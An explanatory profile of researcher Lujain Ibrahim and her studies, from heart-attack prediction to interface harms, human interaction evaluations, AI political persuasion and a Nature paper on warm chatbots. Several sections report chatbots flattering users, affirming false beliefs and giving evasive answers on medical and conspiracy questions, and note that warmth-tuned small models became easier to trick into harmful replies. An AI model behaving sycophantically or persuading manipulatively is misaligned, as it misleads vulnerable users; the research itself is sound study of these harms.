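# Lujain Ibrahim's path from computer engineering to research on how people interact with AI

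## Who is Lujain Ibrahim, and how did she come from engineering to the study of AI and people?

Lujain Ibrahim is a researcher who studies how conversational AI systems affect people's judgment, beliefs and relationships, and how to test for these effects. In June 2026, her website listed her as both a doctoral student in social data science at Oxford and a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Social data science applies computational methods to questions about society. Her best-known paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, found that training chatbots to be warm can make them less accurate. She is not Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind.

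Most of her work concerns language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as the model behind a chatbot. Developers can change an existing model's behavior by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They score models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that are usually posed one at a time, with one reply to each. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. A DPhil is Oxford's name for a PhD.

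### Abu Dhabi and the heart attack paper

Ibrahim, who is Palestinian-Jordanian, studied computer engineering at NYU Abu Dhabi. She graduated with a BS in 2020 and spoke for her class at the online commencement on 27 May, as NYU Abu Dhabi (2020) announced. She had also represented engineering students in the student government and sat on the board of a group for women in science and engineering. After graduating, she worked as a research assistant in the university's Laboratory for Computer-Human Intelligence and, according to NYU Abu Dhabi, published her final-year project with her teammates.

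In that project, Ibrahim, Munib Mesinovic, Kai-Wen K. Yang and Mohamad Eid tried to predict the onset of heart attacks from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They published the work in the engineering journal *IEEE Access* in 2020 as *Explainable Prediction of Acute Myocardial Infarction Using Machine Learning and Shapley Values*.

The team used 713,447 ECG samples from a public database that machine learning researchers in healthcare had not yet explored. Kim, Shin and colleagues assembled the database from one South Korean teaching hospital's records from 1994 to 2013, and described it in *ECG-ViEW II, a freely accessible electrocardiogram database* (2017). It stores each ECG as a short row of numbers, without the waveform. These numbers include the interval between heartbeats and the QRS duration (the time, in milliseconds, that the electrical signal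 takes to spread through the heart's main pumping chambers). The database also includes the patient's sex, a five-year band for year of birth, and the age-adjusted Charlson comorbidity index, a score that rises with age and with other serious illnesses.

Ibrahim and her co-authors trained three kinds of model on this material. A convolutional neural network (CNN) looks for local patterns among neighbouring inputs. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads its inputs in order and carries a running memory of what came before. XGBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Ibrahim posted the code and the detailed results on GitHub, a site for sharing software, as lujainibrahim, in *ecg-view-II-machine-learning*:

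| Model | Accuracy | Area under ROC curve | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.9% | 90.7% | 88.1% | 93.2% |
| RNN | 84.6% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| XGBoost | 97.5% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 99.4% |

Sensitivity is the share of heart attacks that the model detects, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly rules out. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that the model gives a random heart attack case a higher risk score than a random case without one, so guessing would score 50%. XGBoost scored highest on every measure. This is perhaps unsurprising, since methods built on decision trees tend to do well on tables of numbers, and the neural networks had no waveform data.

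Accuracy alone would be a poor guide here, because heart attacks are rare even among hospital patients. *Exploring the segment-wise explainability of electrocardiogram on deep learning-based models*, a study at a different South Korean hospital, used 17,907 ECGs from heart attack patients and 705,482 from other people. A program that always answered "no heart attack" would be right about 97.5% of those recordings but would miss every heart attack. This figure matches XGBoost's accuracy by coincidence, but the match shows that accuracy means little unless one knows how common the disease is in the test data.

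Ibrahim and her co-authors dealt with the imbalance using a standard method called SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique). It creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending similar real ones, so that a model in training cannot do well by ignoring that class.

Their results also allow a rough estimate of how many test cases were heart attacks. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the share of cases that are heart attacks. XGBoost's 93.5% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity give 97.5% accuracy only if that share was about a third. The RNN's figures imply the same share, but the CNN's imply about two thirds, which is inconsistent with the other two. If a third of the cases were heart attacks, always answering "no" would score only about 67%, and XGBoost clearly beats that.

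But a third is far more than a hospital would normally see. One possible reason is that the processing step in the published code includes SMOTE and produces both the training and test files. If so, some test cases may be artificial and could closely resemble training cases, which would inflate the scores somewhat.

If 250 of 10,000 recordings, a more realistic 2.5%, came from heart attack patients and the published sensitivity and specificity held, XGBoost would catch about 234 of the 250 and raise about 59 false alarms, so four in five of its alarms would be right. The CNN would catch about 220 and raise about 660 false alarms, so only one in four of its alarms would be right. Ward staff might well start ignoring the CNN's alarms despite its 89.9% accuracy.

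### What the Shapley values showed

The word "explainable" in the paper's title refers to a second step, in which the team asked which inputs had driven XGBoost's predictions. They used Shapley values, an idea from the branch of game theory that deals with coalitions. Several players win a payout together, having contributed unequally, and the Shapley value is a fair share for each. In machine learning the players are the features (age, sex, QRS duration and so on) and the payout is the model's prediction for one patient. *Risk markers by sex for in-hospital mortality* (2021), a study of other heart patients that used the same method, defines the share of feature *j* as

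$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(val(S \cup \{j\}) - val(S)\bigr)$$

Here *p* is the number of features, *S* is any group of features without *j*, and *val(S)* is the prediction when the model uses only the features in *S*. The bracket on the right is the change in the prediction when *j* is added to the group. The fraction in front weights each group so that the sum is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

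With two features there are only two orders, so the sum is easy to do by hand. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model predicts a 10% risk with no information about a patient, 30% given only that the patient is 75, 14% given only that the patient is male, and 40% given both.

- Age adds 20 percentage points when it comes first (10 to 30) and 26 when it comes after sex (14 to 40). Its Shapley value is the average, 23 points.
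- Sex adds 4 points when it comes first (10 to 14) and 10 when it comes after age (30 to 40). Its Shapley value is 7 points.

The two values sum to 30 points, the difference between 10% and 40%. The values always add up to the full difference, which is much of the method's appeal. Age and sex together add 6 points more than they would separately, and the method splits those 6 points evenly between them.

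These values are for one patient. To rank features over a whole dataset, researchers average each feature's values across patients, ignoring their signs. Otherwise the increases in predicted risk from old age and the decreases from youth would cancel out, and age would look unimportant.

Age was among the features that most influenced XGBoost's predictions. The paper and its code page differ in how much they emphasize sex. In the abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues pointed to the high impact of inputs "such as age and sex", while the code page lists age, the comorbidity index and QRS duration as the top three features and describes sex as "of relatively less importance". Both statements can be true, but the ranking is more specific and seems safer to rely on. If anything, it probably understates the importance of age, because the comorbidity index is itself adjusted for age and the method divides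 the credit between the two features.

Shapley values also describe only the model, so a high value for the comorbidity index means that XGBoost relied on that score. It does not establish that the illnesses behind the score cause heart attacks. Kim and colleagues warned that the index covers only diagnoses made at the one hospital and that researchers should treat it as a reference figure.

### Multiplicity, Beijing and the move to Oxford

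The heart attack paper is conventional engineering research. Alongside this work, Ibrahim developed an interest in how technology affects people, largely outside her coursework. With Alia ElKattan, a friend and fellow student, she founded *Multiplicity*, a youth-led online publication about how the internet affects young people's lives around the world. ElKattan introduced her to the Mozilla Festival, an annual gathering on technology and society run by the foundation behind the Firefox browser. In an interview for Mozilla's *One student's passion for the internet*, Ibrahim recalled that when she was a student in the Arab world trying to understand the social side of the technology she was "studying and building", she knew few people in the field and hardly any young ones. She met more of them at the festival. She volunteered to help organise and design the 2021 edition, whose theme was trustworthy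 AI, and later mentored other volunteers. Some of the people she met there helped to curate *Multiplicity*'s second edition.

Her formal studies then took the same direction. In December 2020 Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua University in Beijing, named her to its class of 2022, chosen from more than 3,600 applicants. She took an MA in global affairs with concentrations in technology and policy, according to her biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. She wrote her thesis on how China had digitised its courts and on the legal technology industry that made this possible, according to the staff page of the Digital Asia Hub. She also held a research post at the Hub, a Hong Kong think tank that works on technology and society in Asia.

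She went from Beijing to the Oxford Internet Institute, the university's department for studying the internet and society, to begin a DPhil in social data science. She most likely started in 2022, though the year isn't given by the institute or on her own website. She told Mozilla she was finishing her master's and would start at Oxford "next year", which probably meant the next academic year, since the profile printed with the interview already lists her as an incoming student. She said she wanted to use computational methods to study questions in AI policy.

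### The Algorithm

Ibrahim and ElKattan kept working together after Abu Dhabi. In March 2023 they won one of Mozilla's Creative Media Awards, which fund artists and designers who explain technology to the public. Mozilla chose 11 projects and gave each between $15,000 and $30,000 (Mozilla, 2023). ElKattan had held an earlier award for *Survival of the Best Fit*, an online game about bias in AI. Their new web game, *The Algorithm*, was about the video feeds of apps such as TikTok and Instagram Reels. They showed it as a work in progress at Amsterdam's documentary festival in November 2023 and launched it on 27 February 2024.

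The player helps a fictional company test its new social media algorithm. As Mozilla (2024) described the game at its launch, the player scrolls through a feed, likes some items and shares others, much as on a real app. Unlike a real app, which shows only the next video, the game also displays in real time what the system does with each action as the feed adapts, so the player can see that a video appeared because of what they did a moment ago.

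Ibrahim and ElKattan said that people talk about TikTok's algorithm as "a mystical force that provides eerily accurate recommendations". They wanted to replace the mystique with a few ordinary concepts. Two of these were personalisation, which fits a feed to a user's past behaviour, and engagement optimisation, which chooses items likely to keep the user watching and reacting. Both can reduce a third, variety, because a system that has learned what holds someone's attention may keep serving more of it. They also raised transparency and how much choice users have over the algorithm.

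They said the game lets users "examine where their agency starts and ends", with agency meaning the user's own control over what happens. Players help shape the feed through their likes and shares, but they can't change what the company has already decided the system will count as success.

It is hard to judge how well the game teaches this. Mozilla's announcement includes no measurement of what players learned, and a simulation of a made-up company's feed can convey the general principle without showing how TikTok in particular ranks its videos. The project found an audience among documentary makers, and Ibrahim presented it at Sheffield DocFest in June 2024. By the time the game launched, she and ElKattan were setting up Decifer Studio, a creative studio to explain to the public how new technologies such as AI work and where they fail.

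Control was also becoming the subject of her doctoral research, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *DPhil Students* page describes as examining how interactions between people and AI undermine "user autonomy and control". In January 2024, a month before the game came out, she joined the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, as a winter fellow to work on safety tests for AI models.

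## What did she argue about testing and governing AI in her first years at Oxford?

Ibrahim's early papers at Oxford mainly argue that, to learn whether an AI system is safe, researchers need to study what happens to the people who use it as well as what the model writes. The argument grew out of her project on user control, one of eight year-long doctoral projects at the Oxford Internet Institute that the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity, funded in November 2023. She planned to start with interface designs that undermine users' autonomy and to build a framework for assessing their effects, as she explained in the institute's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation* (2023). According to the institute's *Evaluating and Enhancing User Control in Human-AI Systems*, people often give AI systems new data about their preferences without knowing it, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result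 is the user's own choice.

Her fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) turned the project towards safety tests. These fellowships give researchers three months for a project, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*. Ibrahim listed GovAI as an affiliation on the testing paper she released that May.

### How a hidden button can do harm

The first paper from the project came out in April 2024, two months after *The Algorithm*, and also dealt with social media feeds. In *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) pointed out that audits of AI systems usually compare a model's inputs with its outputs and leave out the interface through which people use the system. Ibrahim was the lead author, and Luc Rocher and Ana Valdivia, both academics at the institute, were joint senior authors.

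They reviewed 27 articles on harmful designs. Some described dark patterns, which steer people into doing things they would not otherwise do. In a study of ChatGPT, for example, users who wanted to keep their chat history but withhold their chats from training had to find a request form hidden in a help page, and no participant managed it. Other designs gave a system human-like features that invited misplaced trust, buried or overstated explanations of its decisions, or, like autoplay, removed pauses in which people might reconsider. Only about a quarter of the articles mentioned long-term effects, and they did so briefly.

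To fill that gap, Ibrahim and colleagues borrowed from control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat reads the room's temperature, runs the heater, reads the temperature again and adjusts. In their model, DECAI (Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems), the AI takes the thermostat's place and the user takes the room's. The interface does the work of both heater and thermometer, because it presents the AI's output and also collects the user's response. In simplified form:

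$$I_{sensed}(t) = f_I\bigl(I(t),\,A(d)\bigr), \qquad O(t+1) = f_{AI}\bigl(O(t),\ \alpha\, I_{sensed}(t)\bigr)$$

Here *I* is the user's response at time *t*, and *O* is the AI's output. *A(d)* is the effect of a design feature *d* on an action, ranging from demanding it, through encouraging, allowing and discouraging it, to refusing it. The coefficient α sets how strongly the response affects the next output. The system learns only from the response that the interface records, which can differ from what the user wants.

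Their main example was TikTok's "not interested" button, which users could reach only by opening the share menu or long-pressing the screen. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a teenager's feed shows her ten videos about extreme dieting in a day and she wants none of them. The system might record eight rejections and two viewings if the button were in plain view, but only one rejection and nine viewings if it were hidden. Most feeds count watch time as a sign of interest, so hiding the button would lead the next day's feed to include more such videos, even though her preferences are the same in both cases.

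Ibrahim and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis to test and ran no experiment. The size of the effect depends on α and on how the company weighs watch time, which outsiders can't see. The loop might also weaken if a user who is sick of the videos looks for the button. Their second example, in which people ask a chatbot for medical advice, is also uncertain. A typing indicator and a friendly manner may lead people to reveal more and check less, but with time they may come to see the chatbot as more or less like a machine. Only studies that follow people over time could settle this.

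### Testing the person and the model together

Ibrahim's next paper was about how to run such studies. In *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) argued for human interaction evaluations, a term they took from earlier work at Google DeepMind. These evaluations examine how a person uses a model, the outcome, or both. People may write the questions or grade the answers for an ordinary benchmark, but in these evaluations they are the subjects of the test. Ibrahim was again the lead author, with Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of GovAI.

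A benchmark can overstate a danger, since a model that produces falsehoods does little damage if its users spot and reject them. It can also understate one, because some harms appear only when a person and a model respond to each other repeatedly. Benchmark tasks also differ from what people do with chatbots. Ibrahim later co-wrote, with many others, a paper on the construct validity of benchmarks, which means whether they measure what their makers say they measure. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted it in 2025.

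Ibrahim and colleagues proposed designing an evaluation in three stages:

1. **Identify the risk.** Evaluators choose a harm to study and decide whether to measure the total risk or only the extra risk compared with people working without the model.
2. **Describe the use.** They specify the users, the model and the task, and who could get hurt. A user may harm others on purpose, come to harm personally, or harm others by accident.
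3. **Choose the measurements.** They decide whether to study the record of the interaction, its result, or both.

One of their examples concerns hiring. The risk is that recruiters rely too much on a model's scores for job candidates, and the potential victims are the candidates, whom the recruiter has no wish to harm. A suitable measure is the weight of advice, which psychologists usually define as

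$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{initial score}}{\text{model's score} - \text{initial score}}$$

If a recruiter first gives a candidate 50 out of 100, sees that the model gave 80, and settles on 74, the weight is 24/30, or 0.8. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its score.

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed measuring the weight separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, because a weight of 0.8 is neither good nor bad in itself. If the weight is 0.8 in both, the recruiter is not catching the model's mistakes. If it falls to 0.2 when the model is wrong, she is catching most of them, and the model's error rate alone would overstate the danger. They also proposed comparing the weight across groups of candidates. A recruiter who follows low scores more readily for women than for men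 will discriminate even if the model's scores are fair, and testing the model alone could never detect this.

Their other example was about political persuasion. Students and political consultants would each write a 500-word opinion piece, some with a model's help and some without. This would show how much the model helps each group, and whether students using it do as well as consultants working without it. But the plan had experts grade the articles for persuasiveness, which seems an odd choice in a paper about measuring effects on people, since experts may misjudge what changes readers' minds.

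The team, now with Umang Bhatt, reworked the paper as *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (2025). The new version puts more weight on time, focusing on interaction harms, which develop through repeated exchanges between a person and an AI system. Tests of single answers are therefore likely to miss them. The paper also suggests measuring what people do afterwards, such as whether they follow the AI's suggestion to donate money.

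### GPT-4 against political consultants

Ibrahim had by then helped run a large experiment on persuasion that did measure readers' views. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, compared political messages by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with messages by professional consultants. Ibrahim and Kobi Hackenburg, also at the Oxford Internet Institute, contributed equally. The team preregistered the study, filing its main questions and planned analyses in advance, and collected the data in late 2023.

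The 4,955 participants were Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats. Each read three short messages, on vaccine mandates, election rigging and the deportation of immigrants, and then rated their support for each message's position on a 100-point scale. A control group read no messages. GPT-4 wrote some messages without an assigned role and others as a partisan Democrat or Republican, with instructions not to name a party.

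The role-play made little difference. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party did about 1.2 points better than those with no role when they argued for a statement such as "US elections are rigged", and about 1.3 points worse when they argued against one. Chance could easily explain both gaps. The comparison with the consultants was more striking. The table gives GPT-4's lead in points, with a minus sign where the consultants did better.

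| Message | GPT-4 in the role of the reader's party | GPT-4 with no role |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| US elections are not rigged | −1.6 | 0.9 |
| Deportations are a bad solution | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.2 | 1.5 |

GPT-4 clearly outperformed the consultants on the three right-leaning messages, although its 3.4-point lead on deportations was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. It roughly tied with them on the three left-leaning messages. The most likely reason for the difference is that all eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their others, so they don't seem to have put in less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for positions they did not hold. The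 left-leaning messages are therefore the fairer comparison, and a tie with professionals was still notable in 2023. But each position had only three human messages, so one weak message could shift a result considerably.

Readers could not tell GPT-4's messages from the consultants'. The two groups of readers suspected an AI author at about the same rate, between a fifth and a quarter of the time.

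Later studies went well beyond this result. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models in conversation with 76,977 people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, and raised more than three times as much in real donations as the canvassers. Their lead came largely from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) shows that AI persuasion also extends to behavior.

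### Objections, and how far the idea has spread

The most practical objection to tests with people is that they are slow and expensive. A benchmark can score a new model within hours, while Hackenburg and Ibrahim needed almost 5,000 participants to test one model and published their results in a journal about a year and a half after collecting the data. Ibrahim and colleagues replied that most such studies need the same things (participants, records of conversations, surveys), so shared protocols and platforms would make each one cheaper. They added that the findings can improve benchmarks by showing which questions predict real effects. Shared protocols and platforms do seem likely to lower set-up costs, but they do little to save time. Studying the effects of six months of companionship with a chatbot still takes six months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

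Testing for harm may also cause harm to participants. Ibrahim and colleagues recommended preparing and debriefing participants carefully. For the riskiest cases, such as those involving young people or mental health, they recommended using another language model to simulate users. They acknowledged that such simulations can reduce marginalized groups to stereotypes. The people most at risk from testing may therefore also be among the hardest to simulate well.

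Results are also hard to compare because participants steer their conversations in different directions, and findings from one country may not apply well to users in another. Ibrahim and colleagues hoped that standardized tools would help, but researchers have not yet agreed even on what such studies are for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes tests of how much AI helps people with laboratory work, and recommends detailed descriptions of what participants do over formal statistical tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, sets standards for controlled experiments, and avoids "uplift" as a main term because research communities use the word for different questions.

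Finally, experiments on individuals can miss changes to whole professions or institutions. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledged this and called for other kinds of research alongside such experiments.

The approach has spread unevenly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a count that only 9.1% of evaluations of ethical and social risks in 2023 examined people interacting with AI. Most evaluations still tested isolated responses in late 2025, according to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes current practice similarly. But major institutions have tested a few risks with people. Google DeepMind measured effects on people's attitudes and behavior in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in the 2026 contest between AI and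 expert persuaders.

Simulation is a cheaper middle option. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), one model plays a user who pushes a companion chatbot towards unsafe replies, in 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. This can show whether risk rises as a conversation goes on, but not how the replies affect a person, and seven turns are very few compared with months of daily use.

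### Common ground between the United States and China

Ibrahim's work on governance was more collaborative. She was one of many authors of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a catalogue of technical questions whose answers would help governments and companies oversee AI. She had a larger part in an eight-author study of US and Chinese policy, a subject close to her master's degree. She and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum were its core contributors.

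Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects that the United States and China could usefully discuss despite their rivalry. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. They then graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic. "Strong" meant that most of the material agreed, "moderate" that some of it agreed but there were key differences, and "weak" that the two sides mostly differed in understanding or emphasis.

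| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; unexplainable decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

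They made four recommendations based on this. The two governments should discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Technical bodies should work on standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Industry groups should bring Chinese companies into their work on labelling AI-generated content. Unofficial talks between scholars and scientists could discuss newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain level of computing power or using AI to test other AI.

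The two countries could agree on a heading but differ on its content. Both wanted evaluations, but Chinese ones concentrated more on politically sensitive material and American ones on weapons and cyberattacks. American AI companies listed persuasion as a dangerous capability, while Siddiqui and colleagues found little recognition of it in the Chinese documents, even though China already regulates algorithms that can mobilize public opinion. The grades also depend on the researchers' judgment. Two authors categorized each case of overlap separately and discussed their disagreements, but they did not calculate how often they agreed.

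Of the 189 American passages in the comparison, 161 came from the executive branch. Many of these were from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the US government rescinded before the paper came out. Siddiqui and colleagues still expected some continuity, for instance in setting technical standards. They also cautioned that the topics two countries already agree on are not necessarily the ones they most need to discuss.

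## What did she, Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher find about warm chatbots?

Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher found that training language models to answer more warmly made them wrong more often. Error rates rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by more when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief. They released a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026. They tested the models without the human participants that Ibrahim had called for in her earlier work on evaluation.

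Rocher, who co-wrote Ibrahim's paper on interface design, leads the Synthetic Society Lab, which tries to make technology accountable to the public, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Luc Rocher*. Rocher's earlier research showed the limits of "anonymous" data. Hafner studies how developers' choices affect the people who use language models, according to the lab's *Sofia Hafner*. Ibrahim designed the warmth study, wrote the code and drafted the paper. Hafner worked on the experiments and figures, and Rocher helped conceive the study and supervised it.

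The idea came partly from research on human conversation. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, and language models learn from human writing. Ibrahim wondered whether a model trained to sound kind would also learn to avoid disagreement.

### Making a model warm

The team began with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They sampled equally from six types of exchange, including requests for facts, advice and code, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. They included refusals as one type so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests. The team then told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer as if the user's closest friend were speaking, while keeping every fact unchanged. They checked a sample of 50 by hand.

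They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. To track the change in style they used a score called SocioT Warmth, which relies on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In simplified form, the score for a text *x* is

$$\text{warmth}(x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{“My friend said”})}{P(x \mid \text{“The stranger said”})}$$

where *P* is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the text after each opening. The full version also uses lovers, mentors and idols on one side and enemies, examiners and dictators on the other. Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the team compared each original model with its version after two passes.

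Both versions answered questions from four existing sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Disinfo (conspiracy theories) and MedQA (medicine). The team used 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has only 125. They reworded the medical cases as questions about a relative. They then used GPT-4o to grade the free-text answers against the correct ones.

They then added a sentence or two of personal context to the questions. In some versions, the user was sad, angry or happy. In others, the user felt close to the model, looked up to it or treated it as a tool, or had a lot or very little at stake. They also ran each version with a false belief added, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. In all, they graded more than 400,000 answers.

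### What happened to the answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that, on plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for the question set and the language model. The gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user was sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, but shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

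Some of the wrong answers were merely evasive. In the Synthetic Society Lab's summary of the study, a warm model replied, when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Another, when asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, replied that many people believe he did.

These headline figures are almost the same in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The preprint gave the Disinfo figure as 5.2 points and said sadness nearly doubled the gap. It compared the 11.9-point gap with 6.8, the simple average of the five models' gaps on plain questions. The *Nature* version reports a 60% increase because it compares 11.9 with the adjusted figure of 7.43, which is the more consistent comparison.

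The averages hide large differences between models. The preprint's detailed results give the following increases in error rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets:

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
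| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Warm models did worse in every comparison, but sadness widened the gap in only three of the five models. It narrowed the gap in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The finding about sad users is therefore less general than the finding that warmth training reduces accuracy. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, also lost the least accuracy. But it made so few errors to begin with that an increase of 4 percentage points on plain questions still raised its error rate by about half.

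Ibrahim and colleagues wrote that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. When the user stated a false belief, the original models were wrong about a quarter of the time and the warm models were wrong 11 percentage points more often, which is a relative rise of roughly 40%. But the warm models were also wrong 7.6 points more often when the user stated no belief, so only about 3.4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to follow the user. This is still evidence of increased sycophancy, but of a smaller increase than 40%.

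### Seven points, thirty points and thirty per cent

The abstracts of both versions give the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", although the average increase is 7.43 points and none of the four question sets reaches 10 on plain questions. The range seems to describe the worse conditions. Each of the five models was tested in nine contexts (including none), with and without a false belief, which makes 90 conditions in all. The increase reached 10 points in about a third of them, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. The two Llama models reached 10 points only with sad users, and GPT-4o's largest listed increase was 8.1. The top of the range is close to the 27.5 points for Qwen-32b when the user was both sad and mistaken.

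The press release added two more versions. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, wrote that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate" and made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". These are relative changes, which depend on the starting point. Suppose that an original model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and 80 right. The various claims would then imply:

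| Claim about the warm model | Wrong answers in 100 |
|---|---|
| 7.43 points more errors (the average) | about 27 |
| 10 to 30 points more errors | 30 to 50 |
| 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes | 22 to 26 |
| Up to 30% less accurate | up to 44 |

The third claim understates the result, since errors rose by an average of 60% in relative terms across the question sets. The fourth describes the worst case, which readers could easily mistake for a typical one. The University of Oxford published the announcement under the same title, but with "percentage points" instead of "per cent".

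The confusion spread as outlets including the BBC, the *Guardian* and The Verge covered the research. The *Telegraph* reported that friendlier systems were up to 30 per cent less accurate. Earlier, The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported the preprint's 12.1-point increase in errors for emotional users with false beliefs as "12.1 percent more mistakes".

### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with style, so the team ran several checks.

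They first tested the models on two standard benchmarks, MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics. Scores barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the problem in the four larger models. A developer who relied on such benchmarks would probably have missed it.

The researchers also tested whether the warm models had weaker safeguards. Warm and original models refused harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset at similar rates. This may not hold for every model. Cheung and Yang (2026) followed the same rewriting method in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* and found that it made two of four small models easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

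Refusals could also have inflated the gap in medical results between the original and warm versions of the two Llama models, by a few points at most. The original versions declined about 5% of the medical prompts and the warm versions well under 1%. The team didn't grade refusals on these prompts, so the warm versions may have been graded on some harder questions that the originals skipped.

Answer length explains very little of the increase in errors. The warm chatbots' answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. After adjusting for length, the average increase in errors was still 6.99 points.

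As their most important check, the team trained models on the same conversations in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. They tested Qwen-32b and Llama-70b this way in the preprint and added GPT-4o in the *Nature* version. Cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, and they made significantly fewer errors than warm models in 79% of conditions. The team made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual errors introduced in the warm rewriting should have affected both. These results are good evidence that neither the conversations nor fine-tuning itself made the warm versions of these three models less accurate.

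The comparison with cold versions has limits, though. Llama-8b and Mistral-Small had no cold version, and Mistral-Small had the largest gap on plain questions. GPT-4o's cold version was trained at a lower learning rate, so each example changed the model less. A cold style may also improve accuracy by itself, as it seems to have done for Llama-70b, in which case the cold version is not a neutral comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledged that their warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth.

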